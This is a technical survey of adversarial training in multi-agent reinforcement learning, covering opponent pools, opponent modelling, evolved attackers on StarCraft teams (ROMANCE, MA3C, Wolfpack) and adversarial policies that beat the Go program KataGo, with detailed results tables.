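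Vinitsky and colleagues trained Hopper agents against populations of up to eleven adversaries, the most their machines had memory for. Rewards on the friction test rose with up to three adversaries, then generally declined. The total number of training steps was constant, so each of eleven adversaries got about an eleventh of the experience of a lone adversary. Rewards may have declined because the learner practised mostly against poorly trained opponents, but they did not confirm this. They also say they have no good theory of why several adversaries help. The paper on ROMANCE, a later method that evolves its attackers, includes RAP in its comparisons.

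### Up to eighty opponents

If too little training per opponent caused the decline, training every opponent fully should remove it. Czempin and Gleave trained their opponents this way in 2022. The opponents all had the same network design and objective, and differed only in the random seed. Training alternated between the learner and its opponents, and each agent trained for 25 million steps. They then froze the learner and attacked it as Gleave and colleagues had, but trained the adversaries for 50 million steps. For each setting, they trained five learners and three adversaries against each one.

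Czempin and Gleave used two games, one of which was the laser-tag game from Lanctot and colleagues, made zero-sum by having the tagged player lose a point. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to come out ahead against victims trained by self-play. Czempin and Gleave also trained victims against pools of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Larger pools generally delayed the adversary for longer, though the results were noisy. With 80 opponents, the adversary needed almost twice as many steps as against self-play, but the additional delay shrank as the pools grew.

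This protection took 2,025 million training steps (25 million for each of the 80 opponents and the learner), 2,000 million more than self-play. The adversary had to train for at most about 15 million additional steps to overcome it, so the defender needed more than 130 extra steps for each one it added to the adversary's training. Czempin and Gleave argue that this can still be worthwhile if the defender has plenty of computing power and can limit how often outsiders play against the agent.

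Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the pool-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, the adversaries' average score fell after about 20 million steps, so at 50 million steps self-play looked more robust than training with a pool. This probably reflects a weakness in the attack more than the robustness of the victims. An attacker can save its best policy from earlier in training, and Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an adversary against a self-play victim is unstable. The self-play victims also varied widely in robustness, and some were hard to beat, while the pool-trained victims were more alike.

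The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the real target. The defender knows which one and tries to stay close to it, while the aggressor tries to reach it and keep the defender away. At first no adversary could beat its victim. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel that let each player send the other one of 50 meaningless signals, which a perfect player would ignore. With this channel, an adversary playing the defender scored almost twice as much against a self-play aggressor as the aggressor's usual opponent did. The attack failed when the channel had fewer than 25 signals, which supports the earlier suspicion that larger observations make an agent easier to attack.

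Training the aggressor against two opponents removed most of this weakness. After 25 million steps, adversaries did about as well as an ordinary opponent, and they needed at least as much training as the victim before they did better. Pools of 4, 8 and 16 opponents gave no clear further improvement. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to Simple Push allowing only a handful of broad strategies, whereas laser tag allows more variation. This fits the covering argument that the pool size needed depends on how many meaningfully different ways there are to play.

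Adding opponents from new random seeds can therefore keep helping if each gets enough training, but the returns diminish, and training against 80 of them didn't stop a persistent adversary. A pool evolved for diversity would have to do better with the same amount of computation. Czempin and Gleave left open whether fewer opponents would be enough if they were as different from one another as possible.

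### Opponents from several algorithms

Another way to vary the opponents is to train them with different learning algorithms. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StarCraft+*, did this for small StarCraft II battles in which each soldier or vehicle is a separate agent. Researchers usually train such teams against the game's built-in AI, which follows fixed rules. Li and colleagues instead trained the learner against nine fixed opponents, one chosen at random for each battle. Eight were teams trained by different algorithms, and the ninth was the built-in AI.

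They trained teams with two of the algorithms, either against this mixed pool or against the built-in AI alone, and tested them against the built-in AI in four scenarios. Teams trained against the mixed pool found winning strategies sooner in three scenarios, although in one of these the teams trained only against the built-in AI finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of 100%. Training against the pool evidently didn't reduce performance much against a familiar opponent. The result can't show generalisation to unseen opponents, because all the teams had trained against the built-in AI.

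In a second, more informative test, Li and colleagues played teams trained by all eight algorithms against teams that had trained only against the built-in AI. Teams trained against the mixed pool won more often than those trained against the built-in AI. Teams trained in pairs, where two algorithms learn against each other simultaneously, won slightly more often still.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing opponents. But the benchmark allowed up to 10 million steps for paired training and only 2 million for mixed training, so the paired teams may simply have had more practice. The test opponents also came from the same eight algorithms as the pool, which makes them closer to same-source opponents than to outside ones, and no one trained an adversary against the finished teams.

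### Agents that identify their opponent

All the learners described so far use one policy against every opponent, although a given opponent may have a weakness that this policy doesn't exploit. With opponent modelling, the agent adapts by compressing what it has seen of the opponent into a summary z and choosing actions based on both z and the current observation. Training against a pool then also teaches the agent what kinds of opponent exist and how to tell them apart.

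In the earlier pool of Rock and Scissors, the best single move averages 0.5. If the game is repeated against the same opponent, an agent can observe the first round and then win every later round by playing Paper against Rock and Rock against Scissors. An agent that learned to play whatever beats the opponent's last move will also win these later rounds against an unseen opponent that always plays Paper. An agent that learned only to sort opponents into the two original types will either treat Paper as Rock and tie every later round, or treat it as Scissors and lose every later round.

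The same rule is easy to exploit. An adversary that repeats the sequence Rock, Scissors, Paper beats this agent in every round after the first, because each of its moves beats the agent's reply to the previous one. An opponent can influence an agent that adapts to it, much as the blocker could influence the runner through what the runner saw. The equilibrium mixture can't be exploited this way, but it averages only 0.

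Methods differ in what they train the summary to predict. *LIAM* predicts the opponent's current observations and actions, *MeLIBA* predicts the opponent's actions, and *OMG* predicts a future state of the game. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* combines several such predictions with a prediction of the agent's own future rewards, and a network learns how much weight to give each. A simple classifier could use the resulting summary to identify, far more often than chance, which training opponent the agent was facing.

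This method, MIX, generally matched or beat the others against both familiar and unseen opponents, but every method scored lower against the unseen ones. Modelling the opponent can also make an agent worse. In one setting of a predator-prey game where the agent saw only part of the field, *OMG* did worse than an agent with no opponent model, even against opponents it had trained against.

In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to adapt over three consecutive games against the same opponent. After each game, the model writes a note about its mistakes and reads it before the next game. Its reward for each game is the improvement over the previous result. These rewards add up to the result of the last game, so the model can explore in the early games without lowering its total reward.

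The training pool for tic-tac-toe held a random player, players with favourite patterns, and a program that picks moves by simulating possible continuations. Yang and colleagues then tested the model against an unseen opponent, a version of this program with a much larger search budget, which is almost impossible to beat. The model's draw rate rose from 81.2% at first to 100% by the final game. However, the study's main measure counts the model as successful if it has succeeded in any game so far. If draws were counted this way, a player that never adapted and drew each game with probability 81.2% would reach 1 − 0.188³, or 99.3%, after three games. The rise is therefore weak evidence of adaptation, though the model did defend well.

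In the same study, a model trained against one fixed opponent did slightly better than MAGE, which was trained against a pool, when facing the weaker version of the search program, but it took longer to reach 100% against the stronger one. MAGE succeeded 67.2% of the time against the weaker version when search programs made up half the pool, compared with 57.8% when the pool leaned towards players with fixed patterns. In a simple poker game, MAGE reached the theoretical maximum against an unseen near-equilibrium player. Such a player has almost no weaknesses to discover, so this result shows that MAGE avoided mistakes, not that it adapted.

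### Thirty seeds against thirty selected opponents

*An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three pools of 30 opponents. The first came from 30 self-play runs with different seeds, and the second consisted of 30 hand-written scripts. The third came from the paper's own method, OEOM, which used selection and a reward for diversity, and was trained for the same total number of steps as the self-play pool.

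OEOM trains six policies against one another with reinforcement learning and replaces the weakest with a copy of the strongest. A second network predicts from each policy's play which of the six it is. The policy earns a bonus whenever the network's confidence in the correct answer increases, which encourages it to behave differently from the others. After 25 rounds there are 150 saved policies. Jing and colleagues rank these by how well each does against an opponent trained to beat it, then take 30 at equal intervals down the ranking, so the pool includes both weak and strong players.

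The OEOM study trained five kinds of agent on each pool, four with an opponent model and one without, and tested them against unseen opponents at three levels of strength. The opponent changed every ten episodes without warning. OEOM's pool generally gave the best results in these tests, and removing either the diversity bonus or the reward for winning generally worsened the results. This is direct evidence that selection and diversity can improve on random seeds for the same training budget.

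The evidence on adversaries is limited because only one of the three games, in which the agent flees from three predators, is purely competitive. Another is a cooking game where the "opponent" is a partner, and the third mixes cooperation with competition. Jing and colleagues also fixed the test opponents in advance, and they acknowledge that their agents may struggle against opponents that keep learning.

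The agents differed in how much they gained from a better pool. Three of the four agents with opponent models did better than the agent without one during training, but often did worse than it against unseen opponents. The exception was Jing and colleagues' own model, which takes a stretch of the opponent's recent play directly as input and learns to imitate the best response to it. As the pool grew from 6 opponents to 42, this model improved steadily, while some of the others got worse in the predator game.

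## Evolved attackers against teams of agents: the ROMANCE method, 2023 to 2025

Like OEOM, the ROMANCE method builds its pool by selection and rewards opponents for behaving differently from one another. But its opponents aim only to make the learner fail, and the learner is a team of cooperating agents. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared teams trained with ROMANCE to teams trained against a single adversary and to teams trained with RAP, whose adversaries differ only in their random starting weights.

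### Overriding a teammate

The teams fight StarCraft II's built-in AI in SMAC, a standard benchmark of small battles like those in *StarCraft+*. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it. The attacker, which is separate from the enemy army, overrides one agent's action, as if that agent had malfunctioned or been hijacked. It can do this at most K times per battle, since no team could cope with unlimited attacks.

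The teams learn with QMIX, a common method for training cooperating agents. Each agent i has a network that estimates Q<sub>i</sub>(a), the value of taking action a given what the agent has seen so far. The agent takes the action with the highest value. During training, a second network combines the agents' values into one value for the whole team.

At each step, the attacker sees the whole battle and how many attacks it has left, then either picks an agent to attack or waits. It learns only whom to attack and when, because a fixed rule makes the target take whichever action the target itself values least. If a Marine values shooting at 5, retreating at 3 and walking towards the enemy at −1, the attack makes it walk towards the enemy.

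With five agents and eleven actions each, the fixed rule leaves the attacker six options instead of more than fifty. Even so, a 60-step battle allows about 10<sup>15</sup> ways to spread eight attacks over five agents, so a pool can only sample them. As in the covering argument, a team trained on that sample has to respond well to attacks that only resemble the ones it has met.

The rule also limits what agents can learn from the pool. Every attacker forces the same kind of mistake, so attackers can differ only in which agents they attack and when. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on such a rule and suggest attacks on the agents' observations as future work.

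### What the attacker maximises

While the team is frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The team is rewarded for damaging enemies, with bonuses for killing them and winning, and the attacker's reward at each step is the negative of the team's. Yuan and colleagues prove that solving this problem gives the best possible attacker under the fixed rule.

In practice, an attacker that profits from attacking tends to use up its attacks early in the battle and has none left for a better moment. ROMANCE therefore adds a regulariser, a term that penalises the attacker for straying from a reference policy that rarely attacks. The attacker maximises the expected value of

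Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> [r<sub>t</sub> − λ·D<sub>KL</sub>(v ‖ p<sub>ref</sub>)]

Here r<sub>t</sub> is its reward at step t, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and v gives its probabilities of attacking each agent or waiting. The reference policy p<sub>ref</sub> waits with probability 1 − δ and splits the remaining δ equally among the agents. D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of v·ln(v/p<sub>ref</sub>) over all options, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

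The experiments used δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.04. With five agents, the reference policy attacks each one with probability 0.01. An attacker that chooses a particular agent with probability 1 incurs a penalty of 0.04 × ln(1/0.01), or about 0.18. If it waits with probability 1, the penalty is only 0.002. An attack is therefore worthwhile only if its expected return is at least 0.18 higher than that of waiting, which includes the value of saving the attack for later.

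The best policy under this objective chooses each option with probability proportional to p<sub>ref</sub>·exp(Q/λ), where Q is the attacker's own estimate of the option's value. If the attacker estimates that attacking an agent is worth 0.1 more than waiting, it is about an eighth as likely to attack that agent as to wait. If the difference is 0.3, it is 19 times as likely to attack as to wait. The regulariser spread the attacks over the battle, as intended, and the resulting attackers also did more damage than those trained without it.

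### A measure of difference between attackers

A second term rewards the attackers in training for making different choices in the same situation. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each attacker's probabilities v<sub>j</sub> with the average v̄ over all n attackers:

JSD = (1/n) Σ<sub>j</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>(v<sub>j</sub> ‖ v̄)

Suppose that in some situation attacker 1 hits agent A with probability 0.8 and otherwise waits, while attacker 2 does the same to agent B. On average, they hit A with probability 0.4, hit B with probability 0.4 and wait with probability 0.2. Each attacker's divergence from this average is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2), or 0.55, so the JSD is also 0.55. The table compares this pair with two others.

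| Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| Hits A 0.8, waits 0.2 | Hits A 0.8, waits 0.2 | 0 |
| Hits A 0.8, waits 0.2 | Hits A 0.2, waits 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Hits A 0.8, waits 0.2 | Hits B 0.8, waits 0.2 | 0.55 |

Two attackers that always choose different options score the maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69). The measure reflects differences in timing as well as in targets, as the second row shows. ROMANCE averages it only over situations where at least one of the attackers attacks. Attackers spend most of a battle waiting, so an average over every situation would make them all look alike.

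Like other measures based on behaviour, this one can count differences that don't matter. If a team has three identical Marines, an attacker that always hits the first and another that always hits the second get the maximum score, even though the team may need the same response to both.

The full training loss is the attackers' average loss on their own learning problem minus α times the diversity term. The weight α sets how much damage the training trades for diversity.

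### One generation

ROMANCE keeps an archive of attackers, which held 15 on the map 2s3z, and trains four of them at a time. Each of its 800 generations has four steps:

1. Score the archived attackers by the reward they earn against the current team, and select four, favouring high scores.
2. Freeze the team and train the four attackers against it with gradient updates on the full loss.
3. Freeze the attackers and train the team with QMIX in battles against all four.
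4. Offer the four updated attackers to the archive, one at a time.

Step 2 replaces random mutation. In step 3, the agents aren't told when an attack is under way or how many attacks are left. They experience only the effects, so an ordinary method for cooperating agents can train them.

In step 4, the algorithm finds the archived attacker most similar to the new one, as measured by JSD. If the JSD is above a threshold, the new attacker joins the archive. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps one of the two at random. When the archive exceeds its capacity, the algorithm removes the oldest attacker.

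Neither part of this rule protects strong attackers. A weak newcomer can replace a stronger attacker that it resembles, whereas MAP-Elites, a well-known quality diversity algorithm, would keep the stronger one. Deleting the oldest attackers also means that the archive keeps them for a much shorter time than a hall of fame would. If all four newcomers join in every generation, an attacker can be gone after four generations, although its trained descendants may survive. Yuan and colleagues intended the archive to stop the team from forgetting attacks it met early in training, but an attacker with no descendants would soon disappear from it.

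The team trains to maximise its average performance against the four selected attackers. Because selection favours damaging attackers, this average is closer to the worst case than an average over all attackers would be. Dong and colleagues similarly train the learner on the opponents it handles worst.

### Tests on six maps

Yuan and colleagues trained teams in five ways on six maps, with five random seeds for each. The teams trained with plain QMIX and no attacks, with random attacks, against a single adversary, against RAP's population, or with ROMANCE. The single-adversary and RAP attackers used the same regulariser as ROMANCE, so ROMANCE differed from RAP mainly in its diversity term and its archive.

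For the main test, they ran ROMANCE's attacker generator several more times and used the resulting attackers, which none of the teams had met. These are the average win rates in per cent:

| Map (attacks allowed) | Plain QMIX | Random attacks | One adversary | RAP | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z (8) | 26.7 | 48.3 | 56.1 | 64.1 | 81.6 |
| 3m (4) | 20.7 | 66.2 | 86.1 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| 3s_vs_3z (8) | 30.9 | 54.4 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 90.5 |
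| 8m (5) | 42.7 | 55.6 | 66.3 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| MMM (8) | 37.9 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 74.9 | 84.0 |
| 1c3s5z (6) | 35.2 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 45.4 | 66.5 |

The map names list each side's units, so each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots on 2s3z and eight Marines on 8m. ROMANCE was significantly better than the first three methods on every map and better than RAP on four. The paper reports no significant difference from RAP on the other two maps and doesn't name them, but the confidence intervals suggest they are 8m and MMM.

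In selected recordings from MMM, where each side has ten units including a Medivac that heals the others, the ROMANCE team compensated for a disrupted teammate instead of following its usual plan. When an attack drew one unit away from the group, the team retreated until the unit could rejoin, while the plain QMIX team carried on with its assault and took heavy losses. When attacks kept the ROMANCE team's Medivac from healing, its healthy units moved forward to shield a dying Marine.

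Yuan and colleagues plotted the attackers' behaviour on 3m in two dimensions. ROMANCE's attackers were spread widely, while a population whose members differed only in their random starting weights clustered in a few areas and did less damage. This supports the suspicion that RAP's adversaries can converge on the same weakness.

### Other attacks and other budgets

A team trained against attackers might become too cautious to fight well when nobody attacks it. This happened with a single adversary but not with ROMANCE, as the averages over the six maps show:

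| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 95.3 | 74.6 | 32.4 |
| Random attacks | 96.4 | 76.3 | 53.5 |
| One adversary | 87.4 | 69.4 | 57.7 |
| RAP | 93.7 | 80.0 | 69.7 |
| ROMANCE | 96.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 |

Without attacks, ROMANCE performed about as well as plain QMIX on four maps, better on one and worse on one. It also did well against random attacks, even compared with teams that had trained on them. Teams trained against a single adversary handled random attacks worse than teams with no adversarial training.

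ROMANCE led RAP by 13.4 points against the evolved attackers but by only 3.4 against random ones. Against random attackers, there was no statistically significant difference between the two methods on five of the six maps.

Another test changed the number of attacks on 2s3z, where the teams had trained with eight per battle:

| Training | 6 attacks | 8 attacks | 10 attacks | 12 attacks | 14 attacks |
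|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 59.2 | 26.7 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| One adversary | 72.7 | 56.1 | 38.0 | 25.9 | 18.6 |
| RAP | 81.7 | 64.1 | 42.5 | 25.8 | 14.0 |
| ROMANCE | 89.9 | 81.6 | 66.7 | 48.6 | 41.5 |

With 14 attacks, ROMANCE kept about half of its win rate and RAP kept less than a quarter. RAP fell slightly below the single-adversary method, though the difference is well within the margin of error. ROMANCE handled heavier attacks better than the other methods did, but it was hardly robust to them, since it still lost most of its battles.

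### Which parts of the method mattered

Yuan and colleagues tested the diversity term by varying its weight α on 3s_vs_3z. The team did worse when α was 0 or 0.01, while larger values made little difference. They suggest that the archive and selection balance strength and diversity well enough that the exact weight does not matter. The archive still rejected near-copies when α was 0, so this experiment measures only what the term adds to an archive that already favours variety.

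Training against fewer attackers per generation also seemed to lower win rates. On 2s3z, teams won 66.2% of battles against evolved attackers after training with two per generation, 68.8% with three and 81.6% with four. Five and six gave no further gain, at 79.2% and 80.9%. Increasing the archive from 11 attackers to 15 raised the win rate from 71.2% to 81.6%. It was 83.6% with 17 and 78.8% with 19, though most of the differences between neighbouring archive sizes are within the margin of error. The results resemble Czarnecki and colleagues' finding that a pool needs a minimum size, beyond which extra members add little.

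Training with more than the expected number of attacks gave no clear benefit. Against eight attacks, teams trained with nine won 84.4% of the time and teams trained with ten won 80.1%.

### Unseen, but from the same generator

The evolved attackers were outside opponents for the other teams but same-source opponents for ROMANCE, which had trained against attackers made by the same algorithm with the same regulariser, diversity term and archive rule. Yuan and colleagues nonetheless describe the evolved attackers as out-of-distribution for all the methods. The comparison shows that ROMANCE teams learned more than the behaviour of individual attackers, but it gives them an advantage over RAP unrelated to general robustness. ROMANCE's much smaller lead against random attacks suggests that this advantage was large, though random attacks are also easier, which leaves less room for any method to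 stand out.

The attackers were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show what a new attacker could achieve by training against a finished ROMANCE team. The attackers' choice of which agent to target and when doesn't adapt to the team they meet, but the action they force does, because it is always the one that has the lowest value under the team's own networks.

### Corrupting messages instead of actions

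Much the same research group applied the idea to teams whose members send each other messages, in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Each of the N agents in a team sends messages to the N − 1 others, so there are N(N − 1) channels to attack. A single network controlling all of them would have to choose a very large number of values at once. The paper's method, MA3C, divides the work among N smaller attackers, one per sender, which learn together to lower the team's reward. Each attacker adds a limited disturbance to the messages its agent sends.

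MA3C compares attackers by what their attacks do to the team, not by what the attackers choose. A network condenses recordings of the team under attack into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the attackers are. To make the numbers informative, the researchers train the network so that a second one can use them to predict what happens next in the battle or task. This avoids the problem of the identical Marines, because attacks with the same effect on the team count as similar.

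The archive rule is also stricter. If a new attacker is too close to an existing one, the archive keeps only the stronger of the two. Otherwise, the new attacker replaces the oldest. The training loss has no diversity term, so only the archive encourages variety.

The tests covered two mazes of corridors in which agents must reach a goal at the same time, two StarCraft maps, and two versions of a game in which agents must meet at a hidden piece of gold. The table gives success rates, in per cent, against a separate set of attackers that the researchers trained for the tests.

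| Training | Two corridors | Three corridors | StarCraft, 2 Roaches | StarCraft, 10 Banelings | Gold, 4 regions | Gold, 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 9 | 0 | 26 | 57 | 38 | 30 |
| One attacker and its past versions | 63 | 88 | 28 | 61 | 81 | 76 |
| Population without the diversity rule | 57 | 96 | 54 | 61 | 68 | 71 |
| MA3C | 91 | 98 | 67 | 62 | 81 | 76 |

MA3C did best or tied for best on every task, but it beat both other adversarial methods by a large margin on only two. On one of them, the corridor task, results varied so much between runs that the size of the gap is uncertain. On both gold tasks, a single attacker with an archive of its own past versions did as well as a diverse population.

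In the task with three corridors, MA3C teams succeeded 79% of the time against random noise, while teams trained on random noise succeeded every time. Training against an evolved pool of strong attackers evidently doesn't always prepare a team for weaker disturbances that are unlike anything in the pool.

*Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses ROMANCE's diversity term in a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates. The method evolves teammates that the current agents work badly with. It also requires each teammate to do well with some partner, because the search could otherwise produce saboteurs with whom no one could succeed. The agents then learn to work with the new teammates, and the process repeats until the search finds no more incompatible ones. ROMANCE has no equivalent requirement and relies on the limit of K attacks to keep its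 attackers beatable.

### Wolfpack: attacking the agents that help

The best outside test of ROMANCE comes from Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that ROMANCE's attackers target one agent at a time without coordinating successive attacks, so the other agents can learn to help the target. Their own attack, which they compare to wolves hunting, targets the agents that help.

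A Wolfpack attack first overrides the action of one agent, chosen at random. For the next three steps, it overrides the actions of the m agents most likely to respond. To identify them, the attacker calculates how much the first attack lowers the team's estimated value, then how much a single training update based on that drop would change each remaining agent's preferences between actions. It targets the agents whose preferences would change most. It makes each one take the action that is worst for the team as a whole, not the one with the lowest value for that agent.

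In one MMM battle, the attacker first forced a unit forward into enemy fire. It then targeted the Medivac that would have healed that unit, another unit that would have shielded it, and two units shooting at the enemies attacking it. Choosing the four nearest units would have missed the Medivac and the shielding unit.

The timing of the attack also depends on how much damage it is expected to do. A network predicts how the battle will develop and estimates how much damage an attack would do if it began now or at any of the next 19 steps. The greater the expected damage now compared with later, the more likely the attack is to start.

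Lee and colleagues tested ROMANCE using the published code and settings. They also tested their own method, WALL, which trains teams against Wolfpack attacks, and ERNIE, which trains agents to react smoothly to small changes in what they observe and do. All the test attackers came from independent runs. The table shows average win rates over the same six maps, with five seeds per method.

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
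|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| One adversary | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Evolving a diverse pool gave ROMANCE a six-point advantage over RAP against attackers from its own generator, but an advantage of less than one point against Wolfpack. Teams trained only on random attacks did slightly better than both against Wolfpack. Their lead over ROMANCE is not reliable, because each method was ahead on three of the six maps and results varied widely between runs.

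With two other learning methods in place of QMIX, ROMANCE fell behind RAP against Wolfpack. Using VDN, which simply adds up the agents' values, ROMANCE averaged 57.9% and RAP 65.0%. Using QPLEX, a more elaborate method, the results for the individual maps average 57.3% for ROMANCE and 61.4% for RAP. (The averages printed in the paper for these two QPLEX rows are lower and don't match its own map results, though they put the two methods in the same order.)

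### Is the comparison fair?

Lee and colleagues gave every attacker the same number of attack steps, but this favored Wolfpack, which can override several agents in one step. On MMM, two Wolfpack attacks with four follow-up targets each can override up to 26 actions, compared with eight for ROMANCE's attackers. The original budget counts every overridden action, so it would not allow most of these attacks. Part of the damage on the larger maps may therefore come from the number of overrides rather than their coordination.

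On the two maps with three agents per team, Wolfpack had only one follow-up target, so it made as many overrides as the evolved attackers. On 3m, ROMANCE won 85.8% of its battles against evolved attackers but 34.8% against Wolfpack. On 3s_vs_3z, it did better against Wolfpack, winning 98.6% compared with 91.0% against evolved attackers. Extra overrides can't explain the drop on 3m, so a different pattern of attack can be enough to defeat a team that handles its own generator's attackers well.

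The new figures also show that results against evolved attackers can vary considerably between implementations. On 2s3z, with eight attacks in both papers, plain QMIX won 26.7% of its battles in the original study and 54.0% in the new one. ROMANCE's win rate hardly changed, at 81.6% and 79.8%, but its lead over RAP shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 9.4. The teams in the second study may have been better trained, or its run of the generator may have produced weaker attackers.

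### A team that had never met the evolved attackers

WALL's 93.4% against Wolfpack, like ROMANCE's result against evolved attackers, comes from testing a team on the kind of attack it trained against. WALL's 93.6% against the evolved attackers is more impressive, because WALL had never trained with them and still beat ROMANCE, which had. WALL also did better against random attacks than the teams that had trained on them.

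This doesn't prove that coordinated attackers make better training opponents than diverse ones. Lee and colleagues tuned WALL's settings for each map but used the published settings for the other methods. WALL teams also trained against heavier attacks, including several overrides per step, than they faced in most of the tests. In the original study, one or two extra attacks per battle in training brought ROMANCE teams no clear benefit, but that was a much smaller increase.

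Variety contributed to WALL's success, although the method has no archive and no explicit reward for diversity. On 8m and MMM, Lee and colleagues tried a version that always started with the agent whose forced action would hurt the team most. This attack was slightly more damaging on MMM, but teams trained against it were less robust than teams whose attackers chose the first target at random. Trained teams were also weaker when the attacks were concentrated too narrowly on the most damaging moments or spread almost evenly over the battle.

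## Newly trained adversaries against defended Go programs, 2022 to 2025

The attackers used to test ROMANCE and WALL never trained against the finished teams. Training attackers against the finished system is a harder test, and researchers have done this most thoroughly with KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. KataGo's developer has repeatedly added known attacks to its training, and outside researchers have repeatedly trained new adversaries against the updated versions.

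### A weak player that beats KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A connected group of stones is captured and removed when the opponent fills the last empty point touching it. The Go program KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

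In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attackers needed to run the network but did not need its weights. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to the full program, so it first played early versions of KataGo and then stronger ones with more search.

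The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule about passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But when they repeated the attack on the patched program, training produced a completely different strategy.

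The new adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

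The adversary loses to amateur Go players. Czarnecki and colleagues' theory of skill in games allows for such an opponent, which is weak in general but can beat one of the strongest players.

The attack doesn't depend on a memorised sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. In ordinary play, even Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, needed a handicap in his favour for a match against KataGo, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

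### Training on known attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the defended networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits. The retraining took the equivalent of about 1,155 days on one V100 graphics processor.

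One possible explanation was that the defence had not run for long enough. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked KataGo's December 2023 network, which had received over three times as much of this training. The network never lost to the original adversary, but fine-tuning that adversary raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% as much compute as the defence had used. More search by the victim helped, lowering one fine-tuned adversary's win rate from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536.

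Tseng and colleagues also looked for a different kind of attack by starting from a version of the original adversary saved before it had learned to use rings. This produced the "gift" attack, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 network playing at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which that network is already superhuman.

In the gift attack, the victim plays a needless stone that lets the adversary capture two. The victim would normally capture one back, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that seemed lost. KataGo's network even receives a signal marking moves that this rule makes illegal.

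The gift attack was much narrower than the cyclic one. Its win rate dropped sharply once the victim used more than 1,024 visits, and it won no games against two other programs even when they used only four visits. But it was a new type of attack that training on cyclic positions had not prevented.

Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which built larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Its last stage of training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. Including the earlier adversaries it was developed from raises the share to 9%.

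### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer had to balance resistance to attacks against strength in normal games, so adversarial positions made up only a small part of its training. Tseng and colleagues gave attacks a much larger share in a separate experiment, which began with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds they did the following:

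1. Train the victim, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze the victim.
3. Continue training the adversary against it.

The victim faced only the latest adversary in each round, but its training data included the games from every earlier round. These games worked somewhat like an archive of past opponents and seem to have prevented forgetting. With at least 16 visits, each victim usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The adversaries could also still beat earlier victims, so both sides made what Simione and Nolfi call historical progress instead of cycling.

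The final victim beat all eight adversaries from the earlier rounds, though it lost a few per cent of games to some of them. It remained clearly superhuman at ordinary Go but became slightly weaker, losing 66% of games to the network it started from when both used 4,096 visits.

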